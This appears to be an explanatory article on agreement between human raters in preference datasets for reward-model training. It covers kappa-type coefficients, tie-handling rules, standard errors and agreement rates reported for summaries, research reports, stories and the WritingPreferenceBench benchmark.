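# Agreement, rater quality and researcher–labeler alignment in preference datasets

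## Preference comparisons and how agreement between raters is measured

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. For example, a rater reads a forum post and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. Developers of language models collect thousands of these judgments because there is no answer key for a summary or a story. They use the judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to outputs that people prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

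Raters are the people who make the comparisons. Most are labelers, who are paid to do this, and a few are the researchers who run the project. Raters often disagree, and the agreement figure a project reports depends on who they are, what they compare and, more than one might expect, how the project calculates it.

Comparisons replaced ratings out of ten for practical reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) began with ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model being trained changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could pass the quality filter by entering those numbers. It is less clear that comparisons produce more agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate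 students judge the same 720 pairs of chatbot responses in both formats, under deliberately loose instructions. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students reached 0.48 when rating responses singly and 0.43 when comparing them.

### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

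P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an output for the prompt in question, and σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their reward model by minimizing the loss that follows from this rule, averaged over all comparisons:

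loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss function subtracts the rejected output's score from the chosen output's score, converts the gap into a probability, and penalizes the model more the less probable it made the rater's choice. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen output is one point ahead, the probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31; if it is one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. Because the loss depends only on the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point afterwards by giving human-written reference summaries a mean score of 0.

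Disagreement between raters affects the scores because the loss is averaged over their votes. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B and 27 choose B. The average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.73/0.27), or about one point. A larger gap would increase the loss on the 27 dissenting votes by more than it reduced the loss on the other 73. A split vote therefore brings the two scores closer together. It also sets an accuracy ceiling, which is the highest expected accuracy any predictor could have against those raters' labels.

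Some projects show labelers more than two outputs at once. Ziegler and colleagues showed four and asked for the best, to get more information from each prompt labelers read. The probability of a choice is then e^r for the chosen output divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two outputs, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Who agrees with whom

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Labeler–labeler agreement shows whether labelers apply a common standard, and researcher–labeler agreement shows whether it is the standard the project wanted. Researcher–researcher agreement gives some idea of how definite that standard was. If the people who wrote the instructions disagree with each other on a quarter of the pairs, it is hard to blame a labeler for disagreeing with them about as often.

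These figures are easy to mix up, and Ziegler and colleagues did so. Their main text gives 46% as the agreement rate between authors and labelers on summaries of Reddit posts. The table in their appendix gives 46% as the rate between labelers, 38% between an author and a labeler, and 61% between authors, on a best-of-four choice where guessing would give 25%. The same swap affects their figures for a second task, on the sentiment of story continuations. The table is probably more reliable, because it labels each row and includes error margins. If it is right, labelers agreed with each other on summaries somewhat more often than with the researchers who had instructed them, and agreement between researchers and labelers was lower than the main text implies.

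Even when it is clear which groups are being compared, agreement rates are comparable only if they were measured on the same material. Stiennon and colleagues report 77% researcher–labeler and 73% researcher–researcher agreement, both on pairs of summaries from one particular model. Their labeler–labeler rate of 72% comes from the whole training set, where they estimate researcher–labeler agreement at 73%. Most of the gap between the 77% and the 72% therefore comes from the choice of pairs, not from labelers agreeing more with researchers than with each other.

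### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree on half of all two-way choices. Kappa removes that head start:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means that the raters systematically oppose each other. If raters agree 73% of the time on two options that they choose equally often, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46. Labelers making a best-of-four choice agreed 46% of the time. If their choices spread evenly, chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.28. Under the same assumption, the 61% agreement between Ziegler and his co-authors gives a kappa of 0.48, slightly above the kappa for 73% on pairs, although the raw percentage is 12 points lower.

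On a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, warn against general cut-offs like these and against comparing values across studies.

The versions of kappa differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 summaries is accurate. The first says yes to 80 and the second to 60, and they agree on 80 of the 100.

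| Coefficient | Source of the chance estimate | Chance | Result | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own share of yes and no | 0.560 | 0.545 | Two raters who label the same items |
| Fleiss' kappa | The shares pooled over all raters | 0.580 | 0.524 | Several raters, equally many per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, adjusted for sample size | 0.578 | 0.526 | Missing ratings, or ordered scales |
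| Gwet's AC1 | Twice the pooled yes share times the pooled no share | 0.420 | 0.655 | One answer far more common than the other |

Cohen's kappa accounts for the first rater's leniency when estimating how often the two raters would agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa treats the raters as interchangeable, so their difference in leniency lowers the score. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can give partial credit when two ratings on an ordered scale are close. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures for language data, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item. Zapf and colleagues describe it as closer to Fleiss' kappa, and the results in the table support their view.

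The choice of agreement coefficient for a preference dataset often depends on how each one handles missing ratings. A typical project collects one label for most comparisons and several for a small shared pool, with different labelers on each item. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item, so an analyst has to discard the incomplete ones. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of their simulated ratings at random, Krippendorff's alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%.

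AC1 was developed because of a well-known problem with Cohen's kappa, which can be low even when raters agree on most cases if one answer is much more common than the other. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. One pair agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients (89%), judging it absent in 16 and present in one. Each clinician judged it absent in 17 patients overall, so expected chance agreement under Cohen's formula is 0.81 and kappa is only 0.44. Under AC1, expected chance agreement is 0.19 and the coefficient is 0.87.

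The choice between kappa and AC1 depends on what one wants to measure. Kappa is low here because the clinicians saw very few positive cases, which leaves little evidence of whether they can recognize one. AC1 uses a different model of guessing, in which chance agreement on a yes/no question never exceeds one half. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing one with the other changes the quantity being estimated. It seems sensible to report both, preferably by a decision made in advance, as in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). Two annotators in that study had 74% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.60.

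The choice of agreement coefficient matters rather little for pairwise preferences. If the software shuffles which output appears first, raters choose "first" and "second" about equally often, so chance agreement is close to one half whichever coefficient is used, and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators agreed on 72.1% of their picks, which gives 0.44 by this formula; the computed Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The choice matters a good deal for the side questions that projects attach to a comparison. The same annotators answered yes to one yes/no question only 11.8% of the time, and for that question kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85.

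### What to do with ties

Raters sometimes find two outputs equally good, and projects do not agree on how to count that. Stiennon and colleagues drop every comparison on which either rater is indifferent. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources, count a tie against a choice as half an agreement. Here are eight invented comparisons scored both ways:

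| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Ties dropped | Tie counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | A | B | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | A | Tie | – | 0.5 |
| 8 | Tie | B | – | 0.5 |
| **Agreement** | | | **5 of 6 = 83%** | **6 of 8 = 75%** |

Counting a tie as half an agreement gives the rate expected if the indifferent rater had chosen at random. Dropping ties removes the pairs that at least one rater found too close to call. The remaining pairs are usually easier, so the agreement rate rises. The increase depends on how many ties there are. If one rater calls a tie on a fifth of all comparisons, a rate of 73% under the half rule corresponds to 79% with ties dropped. The summarization project and WebGPT both report labeler–labeler agreement of 72 to 73%, but these similar figures do not imply the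 same level of consensus.

The choice of tie rule makes an even larger difference with real votes. Dsouza and Kovatchev let their students answer "no preference", and they did so 20% of the time. Two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if a "no preference" from either student counts as compatible with any answer. It is about 70% if a "no preference" from only one of them counts as half an agreement, and about 72% if ties are dropped. Readers therefore need to know the tie rule to interpret an agreement rate. Weighted kappa, which treats "no preference" as the midpoint between A and B and penalizes opposite choices most, was 0.40.

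### How precise an agreement rate is

Projects usually measure agreement on a small shared sample, since every extra label on an old comparison is one fewer on a new one. For an agreement rate p from n independent comparisons, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 73% agreement, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points for 100 comparisons, 2.0 for 500 and 1.4 for 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with 100 comparisons it runs from 64% to 82%. Ziegler and colleagues had two authors label 100 shared queries and reported 61 ± 5% agreement; the formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points. The standard error of kappa is the standard error of agreement divided by (1 − chance agreement), which doubles it when there are two balanced options. A kappa of 0.46 from 100 pairs therefore has a standard error of 0.09.

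Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and that researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The ± figures are single standard errors, about half as wide as the 95% margins many readers will assume. If we treat the two rates as independent, the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. These figures therefore don't show that labelers agreed with researchers more than researchers agreed with each other.

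The formula also gives too narrow an interval when comparisons are not independent, for instance when five labelers judge the same pair and an analyst counts all ten pairings of labelers as separate evidence. A bootstrap is safer. The analyst draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the ratings of each drawn item together, and recomputes the coefficient. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, such intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the standard large-sample interval for Fleiss' kappa did so too rarely.

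### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, the degree to which raters reproduce one another's judgments. Whether they judged what the project wanted them to judge is a separate question, called validity.

Suppose researchers want the more faithful of two news summaries, and in each of 100 pairs exactly one summary contains an invented fact. The labelers are in a hurry, so they skip the article and choose the more detailed summary, apart from random slips on about 5 pairs in 100. In 80 of the pairs, the invented fact makes its summary the more detailed one. Any two labelers will then agree on about 90% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.81, which Landis and Koch would call "almost perfect", but only about 23% of the labels are correct. Hiring more labelers with the same habit and taking a majority vote lowers that share to 20%, because the vote cancels the slips. A reward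 model trained on these votes would learn to favor invented detail.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

Labelers can also depart from the intended standard without rushing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the questions cannot reveal this problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers next month. Agreement between labelers cannot reveal it either if most of them share that reading.

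Researcher–labeler agreement can show, at least in part, whether labelers are judging the right thing. In the invented example, a researcher who read the articles would match the labelers on about 23 pairs in 100 and would know at once that something was wrong. The check assumes that the researchers are judging the right thing. Stiennon and colleagues openly define a good summary by their own judgment and measure labelers against it.

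## How often raters agree on summaries

Even the researchers who set that standard agreed more often on some pairs of summaries than on others. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in a sentence or two, starting with models that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Two researchers made the same choice about 80% of the time when they compared a summary from one of these models with the one written by the post's own author. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single model that had gone on to learn from human preferences. The summaries in these pairs were high-temperature samples, meaning that the model picked words with a good deal of randomness and so could produce two different summaries of the same post.

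Agreement rose to about 95% on pairs that the researchers had discussed. In a discussion, one person can point out a detail that the other missed, or persuade the other to change their mind. The 95% figure suggests that the researchers could settle most of their disagreements, but it is not a good measure of how often two people working alone would agree.

Labelers agreed with the researchers on about 65% of comparisons when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest pairs, and on about 85% when the most proficient labelers judged the easiest pairs. The range therefore reflects both labeler skill and pair difficulty. Difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the 20-point range, since the researchers' agreement with each other varied by 15 points depending on the type of pair.

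Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often labelers agreed with each other on several kinds of pairs. The ± figures are single standard errors.

| Raters | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Two summaries from one preference-trained model | about 65% |
| Researchers | Imitation-trained model against the human summary | about 80% |
| Labelers | Two summaries from a small imitation-trained model | 68.6 ± 1.7% |
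| Labelers | Two summaries from a larger imitation-trained model | 70.8 ± 2.6% |
| Labelers | Two summaries from a larger preference-trained model | 60.4 ± 5.9% |
| Labelers | Two news summaries from one model | 66.9 ± 4.3% |
| Labelers | Final evaluation, models against human summaries | 73 ± 2% |
| Labelers | All training comparisons | 72% |

The labelers, like the researchers, seem to have found pairs from the preference-trained model hardest to compare. The 10-point drop in agreement from the larger imitation-trained model is uncertain, with a standard error of about 6 points. A drop is plausible, though, because raters have little basis for choosing between two excellent summaries, and the preference-trained model probably produced more such pairs. In a separate evaluation, labelers gave its summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation-trained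 model of the same size. If scores within a pair were independent, both summaries would be perfect in about 20% of the preference-trained model's pairs and 4% of the other model's.

Agreement on news summaries was 4 points lower than on Reddit summaries from the larger imitation-trained model, with a standard error of about 5 points. The model that wrote the news summaries also sampled with less randomness, which tends to make two summaries more alike, and the labelers had somewhat different instructions. The lower figure therefore does not show that news is harder to judge than Reddit posts.

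The 72% for the training set is an average over several kinds of pairs, and a different mixture would have produced a different average. According to the label counts in the paper's appendix, about 44% of the comparisons were between a model's summary and the human-written one, 27% were between two summaries from the same imitation-trained model, and 13% were between two from the same preference-trained model. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the figures from this 2020 data don't measure how well people agree about summaries from present-day systems.

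### Why the gap in quality matters

Suppose each rater has probability p of choosing the better of two summaries. Two raters working independently both choose it with probability p² and both choose the other with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, two raters agree half the time when the summaries have equal scores. They agree 61% of the time when the scores differ by one point, 79% at two points, and 91% at three. If all pairs of one type had the same gap, the researchers' agreement rates of 65% and 80% would correspond to gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1 points.

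*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studies how agreement in the training data affects reward models. It prints two pairs of summaries from the same dataset that show both extremes of agreement, each with 22 votes. Raters split 11 to 11 on the first pair, which summarizes a post about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries ask whether the writer should revisit places from childhood or go somewhere new, and one also asks for the best route.

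The other post is by someone dating a married man. One summary explains that he has separated from his wife but still lives with her, and that the writer's friends do not support the relationship. The second summary leaves out the separation and includes a confusing sentence about what friends see when they look at the writer. All 22 votes went to the first summary, which is clearer.

Two of the 22 voters drawn at random agree 48% of the time on the road trip pair and always on the relationship pair. A dataset split evenly between pairs like these two would have an average agreement rate of 74%, close to the 72% for the whole training set. An average in the low seventies can therefore come from pairs that are all moderately difficult, or from a mix of pairs that split raters about evenly and pairs with an obvious choice. We need several votes on each pair to distinguish these cases.

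Gooding and Mansoor argue that the difference in quality between two summaries strongly influences agreement, but they do not measure quality separately from the votes. This creates some risk of circular reasoning, because we infer a large gap from the raters' agreement and then use the gap to explain that agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with minimal edits, then asked other labelers, who did not know which version had been edited, to choose between the two. This second group preferred the edited version about 85% of the time. The two versions were often nearly identical, so similar wording does not by itself make a pair hard to judge, and the choice can be easy when the only difference is a corrected mistake.

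Judges also preferred the edited version more often when the edit lengthened the summary (89% of the time) than when it shortened it (76%). A cut makes a summary more concise but may remove something another reader wanted, so people are more likely to disagree about whether it is an improvement.

This kind of trade-off can split labelers even when two summaries are very different. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post in which a bride-to-be, whose mother left when she was 14, worries about crying while she tries on wedding dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose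 the accurate one.

A small gap in overall quality can therefore mean that two summaries are much the same, or that each has a serious fault and raters weigh the faults differently. The researchers gave labelers a list of six qualities, roughly in order of importance, and told them there were no fixed rules for trading one off against another. The researchers hand-picked the wedding example from ten comparisons with divided votes, so it does not show how common such trade-offs are.

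### How the form of the question changes agreement

A project can change its agreement rate without changing its raters or its summaries, simply by asking a different question.

**Choosing from more options.** Kappa corrects for the lower chance agreement in a best-of-four choice, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used, but it does not make that choice equivalent to a choice between two. Suppose one output is a point better than its equally good rivals. When raters compare it with one rival, two raters agree 61% of the time, for a kappa of 0.21. With three rivals, its advantage over each is the same, but raters have more ways to miss it. It gets 48% of the votes and each rival gets about 17%, so two raters agree only 32% of the time and kappa is 0.09.

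Ziegler and colleagues stopped asking raters to score each output from 1 to 10 because raters used the scale unevenly and their scores drifted. An analyst can still recover a preference from unevenly used scales by comparing the two scores each rater gave. If one rater gives two summaries 8 and 6 and another gives them 6 and 4, their scores differ, but both prefer the first summary.

Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from their students' ratings of chatbot responses. Two students' ratings implied the same preference on 54% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.38. This is close to the 59% and 0.40 for the students' direct choices.

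The form of the question made a much larger difference to individual pairs. When the same student judged the same pair in both forms, the two answers gave the same preference only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when they chose directly. The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one form were mostly not the ones that caused it in the other (correlation 0.2). Discarding the most disputed pairs would therefore remove a largely different set depending on which question the students had answered.

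Some of this inconsistency may not be caused by the form of the question. Each student answered each form only once, so we do not know how often a student would have changed a direct choice on seeing the same pair again.

A more recent experiment found that experts clearly agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same aspects. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings in a category. They then measured how well the experts' rankings matched using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Kendall's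 W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective aspects.

Part of the difference might come from how much information each ranking contains. A five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings tied, whereas each expert saw each painting in about 24 comparisons per aspect. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage in control experiments with equal numbers of judgments. But agreement between complete rankings is different from agreement on a single pair. A typical preference dataset has one or a few labels per pair and no ranking for each labeler, so the experiment with students resembles it more closely, although neither experiment used summaries.

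Raters who score coverage and accuracy separately don't have to weigh one against the other. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In one of their examples, a summary that only repeated the post's title scored 7 for accuracy and coherence, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. Two labelers could easily agree that such a summary contains nothing false, even if they disagreed about its overall score.

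But raters still need to agree on how serious a fault must be before it counts. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024), seven professional proofreaders ranked three summaries of each news article they read and answered separate questions about factuality and text quality. The researchers had expected much higher agreement on factuality than they found. They suggest that the proofreaders may have differed in their tolerance for small errors, such as vague wording, or that checking facts was mentally taxing. Stiennon and colleagues tried to set the threshold in advance by limiting a summary to 5 out of 7 for accuracy if it contained any statement, however minor, that the post did not support.

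Raters can also judge one claim at a time. In *FABLES* (2024), people who had read a whole book judged whether individual claims in a summary of it were faithful to the book. For two books, a second reader judged the same claims, and the two sets of labels matched 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.621. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 77%, presumably because most of the claims were faithful. On an evenly balanced choice between two summaries, a kappa of 0.62 would mean agreement of about 81%, well above the 72% in the Reddit data. Two books are a small sample, and even with reliable claim labels, someone still has to decide how to weigh missing plot points against false claims when judging which summary is better.

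Ziegler and colleagues suggested that a rater could describe a problem with a summary, or propose a correction, instead of picking a winner. Two raters may disagree about which problem is most important, but each may still accept that the problem the other found is real. In the wedding example, a labeler who prefers the broader summary could readily agree that it misstates the bride's doubts.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed this but did not measure whether it raises agreement. Evidence from translation suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Song and others in which translation raters agreed more when comparing outputs side by side than when marking errors in one output at a time. However, the proposal and the study test agreement differently. It is easier to accept an error that someone else has pointed out than to mark it independently. A project that asks raters for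 flaws should therefore probably measure how often a second rater accepts a flaw, not how often both raters name it.

Before labelers on the Reddit project saw a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean. Someone who has already read the post can fill in whatever a summary leaves unclear, often without noticing. For example, the sentence about what friends see is puzzling on its own, but a reader who knows the story might guess its meaning. Stiennon and colleagues found that writing down interpretations first brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. They do not report agreement with and without this step, so its effect on the agreement rate is unknown.

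**Labeler confidence.** The same labelers used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. The agreement rates ignore this confidence, so a slight preference counts as much as a firm one. For each labeler, the researchers could set a confidence level above which they expected 80% of the labels to match the researchers' own. This suggests that much of the disagreement was over choices the labelers were unsure of.

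The annotation interface can also influence how much people agree when they compare summaries, according to an earlier study led by Gooding that Gooding and Mansoor cite.

### Comparing agreement rates from two datasets

Some published agreement rates look much lower than those in the Reddit data. In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowd workers compared summaries from two systems on a five-point scale. Their judgments matched the majority 50.3% of the time for summaries of student responses, 47.6% for reviews and 46.3% for news.

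These figures aren't directly comparable with the 72% from the Reddit project, because a worker's own vote helps to form the majority and there were five possible answers instead of two. The researchers calculated that random clicking would give 45.7% agreement. If we rescale the three rates as kappa does, so that random clicking is 0, they become 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. On the same kind of scale, 72% agreement on a balanced pair is 0.44.

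Agreement in the 2018 study was poor, but it is hard to tell why. Of 160 workers, 39 failed the quality checks. Many of the summaries were also around 200 words long, and the researchers thought people struggled to judge which of two long summaries was closer to a human-written one. The Reddit project used trained contractors, very short summaries and a different question, any of which could have raised its agreement rate.

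The mix of hard and easy pairs in a dataset can change the agreement rate even when the raters and instructions stay the same. Suppose one dataset has 80% hard pairs and 20% easy ones, and another has the opposite proportions. If the same researchers labeled both, agreeing on 65% of hard pairs and 80% of easy ones, their overall agreement would be 68% on the first dataset and 77% on the second. A reader might mistake this difference for a sign of better raters or clearer instructions.

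A fair comparison of two groups of raters needs pairs from similar sources, in similar proportions, with summaries of similar length and quality. The raters need the same question, the same number of options and the same definition of a good summary, and they need to answer independently. The definition is easy to overlook. Gooding and Mansoor cite a review that found over 200 variations in terminology in annotator guidelines. The analyst also has to treat ties the same way and calculate the same statistic for both groups.

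It is usually simpler to give both groups a shared sample of pairs, with the same instructions and screen. If nobody can relabel the existing datasets, an analyst can compare agreement separately for each type of pair, or reweight one dataset to match the other's mix of pairs. In the example above, either method would show that the two sets of labels were equally reliable. Reweighting requires a record of which model wrote each summary and at what sampling temperature, so a project should publish these details with its labels.

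## How often raters agree on stories, reports and other writing

Recent figures don't show clearly lower agreement on stories and long reports than on two-sentence summaries, even though longer texts give readers far more to disagree about. Two raters agreed on about 71% of pairs of research reports in one 2026 dataset and about 80% of pairs of stories in another, compared with 72% for the Reddit summaries. Raters often agree much less when they score a single quality, such as originality.

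### Research reports

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between reports by AI research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find. One query was about which cat breed most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat, and what coat and eye colors that breed usually has. For each of 5,651 pairs, three people from a pool of 16 chose the report they preferred overall. The raters, whom the paper calls experts, all had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long reports critically, but they did not need professional knowledge of the subject.

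Two raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% interval from 0.412 to 0.444.

Some of the project's decisions probably lowered this agreement rate. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each query, because a model would learn little from an obviously weak one. They also banned ties, so a rater who could not choose between two reports had to guess. The Reddit project left such pairs out when it calculated its agreement rate.

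Other decisions probably raised agreement. Raters had to match the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before they started. When a choice was close, they considered whether the report answered the question, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order. The researchers also reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4. The 71.4% is therefore close to the Reddit figure partly by coincidence.

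Agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If raters chose each of the two options equally often, these values correspond to agreement on about 75%, 74%, 69% and 67% of pairs. Lv and colleagues suggest that claims about law are easier to verify, while judgments about the arts are inherently subjective. This is plausible, but the paired reports about the arts may also have been closer in quality.

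Lv and colleagues also treat the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, although the two are different quantities.

### Stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had three native English speakers with professional creative writing experience compare 500 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a small language model, and the other from the same model after extra training in fiction. The annotators did not know which was which.

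Any two of the three annotators agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8%. On each of the other 29.2%, exactly one of the three possible pairings of annotators agreed, so the average agreement between two annotators was 70.8 + 29.2/3, or about 80.5%.

This does not mean that stories are easier to judge than research reports. The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and some of the untrained model's faults are obvious. In one printed example, about a former hacker on a first date, the untrained model repeats several sentences almost word for word. Readers would probably disagree more often about two good stories by the same model, as happened with summaries from the preference-trained model in the Reddit project.

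The reported Fleiss' kappa is 0.548, which is lower than one would expect from 80.5% agreement on a two-way choice, probably because the researchers calculated it from which model won rather than from the order in which the stories appeared. If two annotators each pick the trained model 70.5% of the time, they will agree on 58% of pairs by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.53. If chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be 0.61. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.428 for research reports, which is consistent with 50% chance agreement.

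### WritingPreferenceBench: a benchmark of agreed pairs

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a test set for reward models. The set contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to functional documents such as product manuals. It is meant to test whether models can recognize better writing when neither text has an obvious error.

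Two writing instructors drafted the tasks and used a language model to expand them. Twenty models then wrote five responses to each task. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses because they contained serious errors or ignored the task.

Eleven annotators judged the remaining texts, four in English and seven in Chinese. They had passed a test of their ability to critique creative writing, and they completed eight hours of training. This included 50 practice examples, with group discussion of disagreements. The annotators did not compare texts directly. They scored each one separately on a 4-point scale:

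| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Creative, stylish and good enough to publish |
| 2 | Competent and complete, but predictable |
| 1 | Formulaic, with little creative engagement |
| 0 | Fundamentally flawed or off topic |

*Beyond Correctness* included a pair of texts in its benchmark if at least two of three annotators scored the same text higher, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts passed a check for confounding differences such as length. The annotators' training ended with a measurement of agreement between them, but the paper does not report the result.

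Because WritingPreferenceBench filters its pairs, a reward model's accuracy on it measures how often the model recognizes a difference that most annotators noticed, rather than how often it predicts people's choices on an ordinary sample. Suppose a strange story receives scores of 3, 1 and 1, while a conventional one receives 2, 2 and 2. Two of the three annotators prefer the conventional story, but the averages differ by only a third of a point, so the project will discard the pair if it applies its one-point rule to averages. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the pairs on which readers' tastes differ most, even though its stated subject is subjective preference.

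Some pairs also pass the filter because annotators agree by chance. If three annotators gave every text a random score from 0 to 3, about 63% of pairs would still pass the two-out-of-three rule. About 35% of all pairs would pass and also have a gap of at least one point between the two texts' average scores. Trained annotators will do much better, but without an agreement rate we can't tell how many labels are due to chance. The project could estimate this number by asking new annotators to judge the pairs it kept.

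Models could still get some pairs right from differences in length or plain errors. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts account for much of the gap (the medians are 962 and 792). The scoring guide also allows a 1 for a text in the wrong language or with awkward wording.

**How models scored.** The benchmark's creators tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

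| Type of model | Number | Average accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only output a score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% (English) |
| Reward models that write out reasoning first | 3 | about 65% | 81.8% (English) |
| General language models used as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% (English) |

The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reward models that reason first, but this is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The 65% in the table is the average for all three models across both languages.

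*Beyond Correctness* describes the 52.7% score for ordinary reward models as no better than chance. This is true of the group, but one model scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, where guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Two other models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake.

The paper also emphasizes large differences in scores between genres, such as one reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Almost every model's score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. If so, 18.2% is two correct answers out of 11, and the score of a model that guessed would have a standard error of about 15 points. Differences between the smaller genres are therefore weak evidence that models judge some kinds of writing much worse than others.

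The best English score was 81.8% on 1,200 pairs, which no model could reach if most of the labels were arbitrary. The ordinary reward models' poor results must therefore come largely from the models rather than the labels.

### Agreement on separate qualities

In most of the available figures, raters agree less when they judge one quality at a time than when they weigh several together, even though judging a single quality involves no trade-offs.

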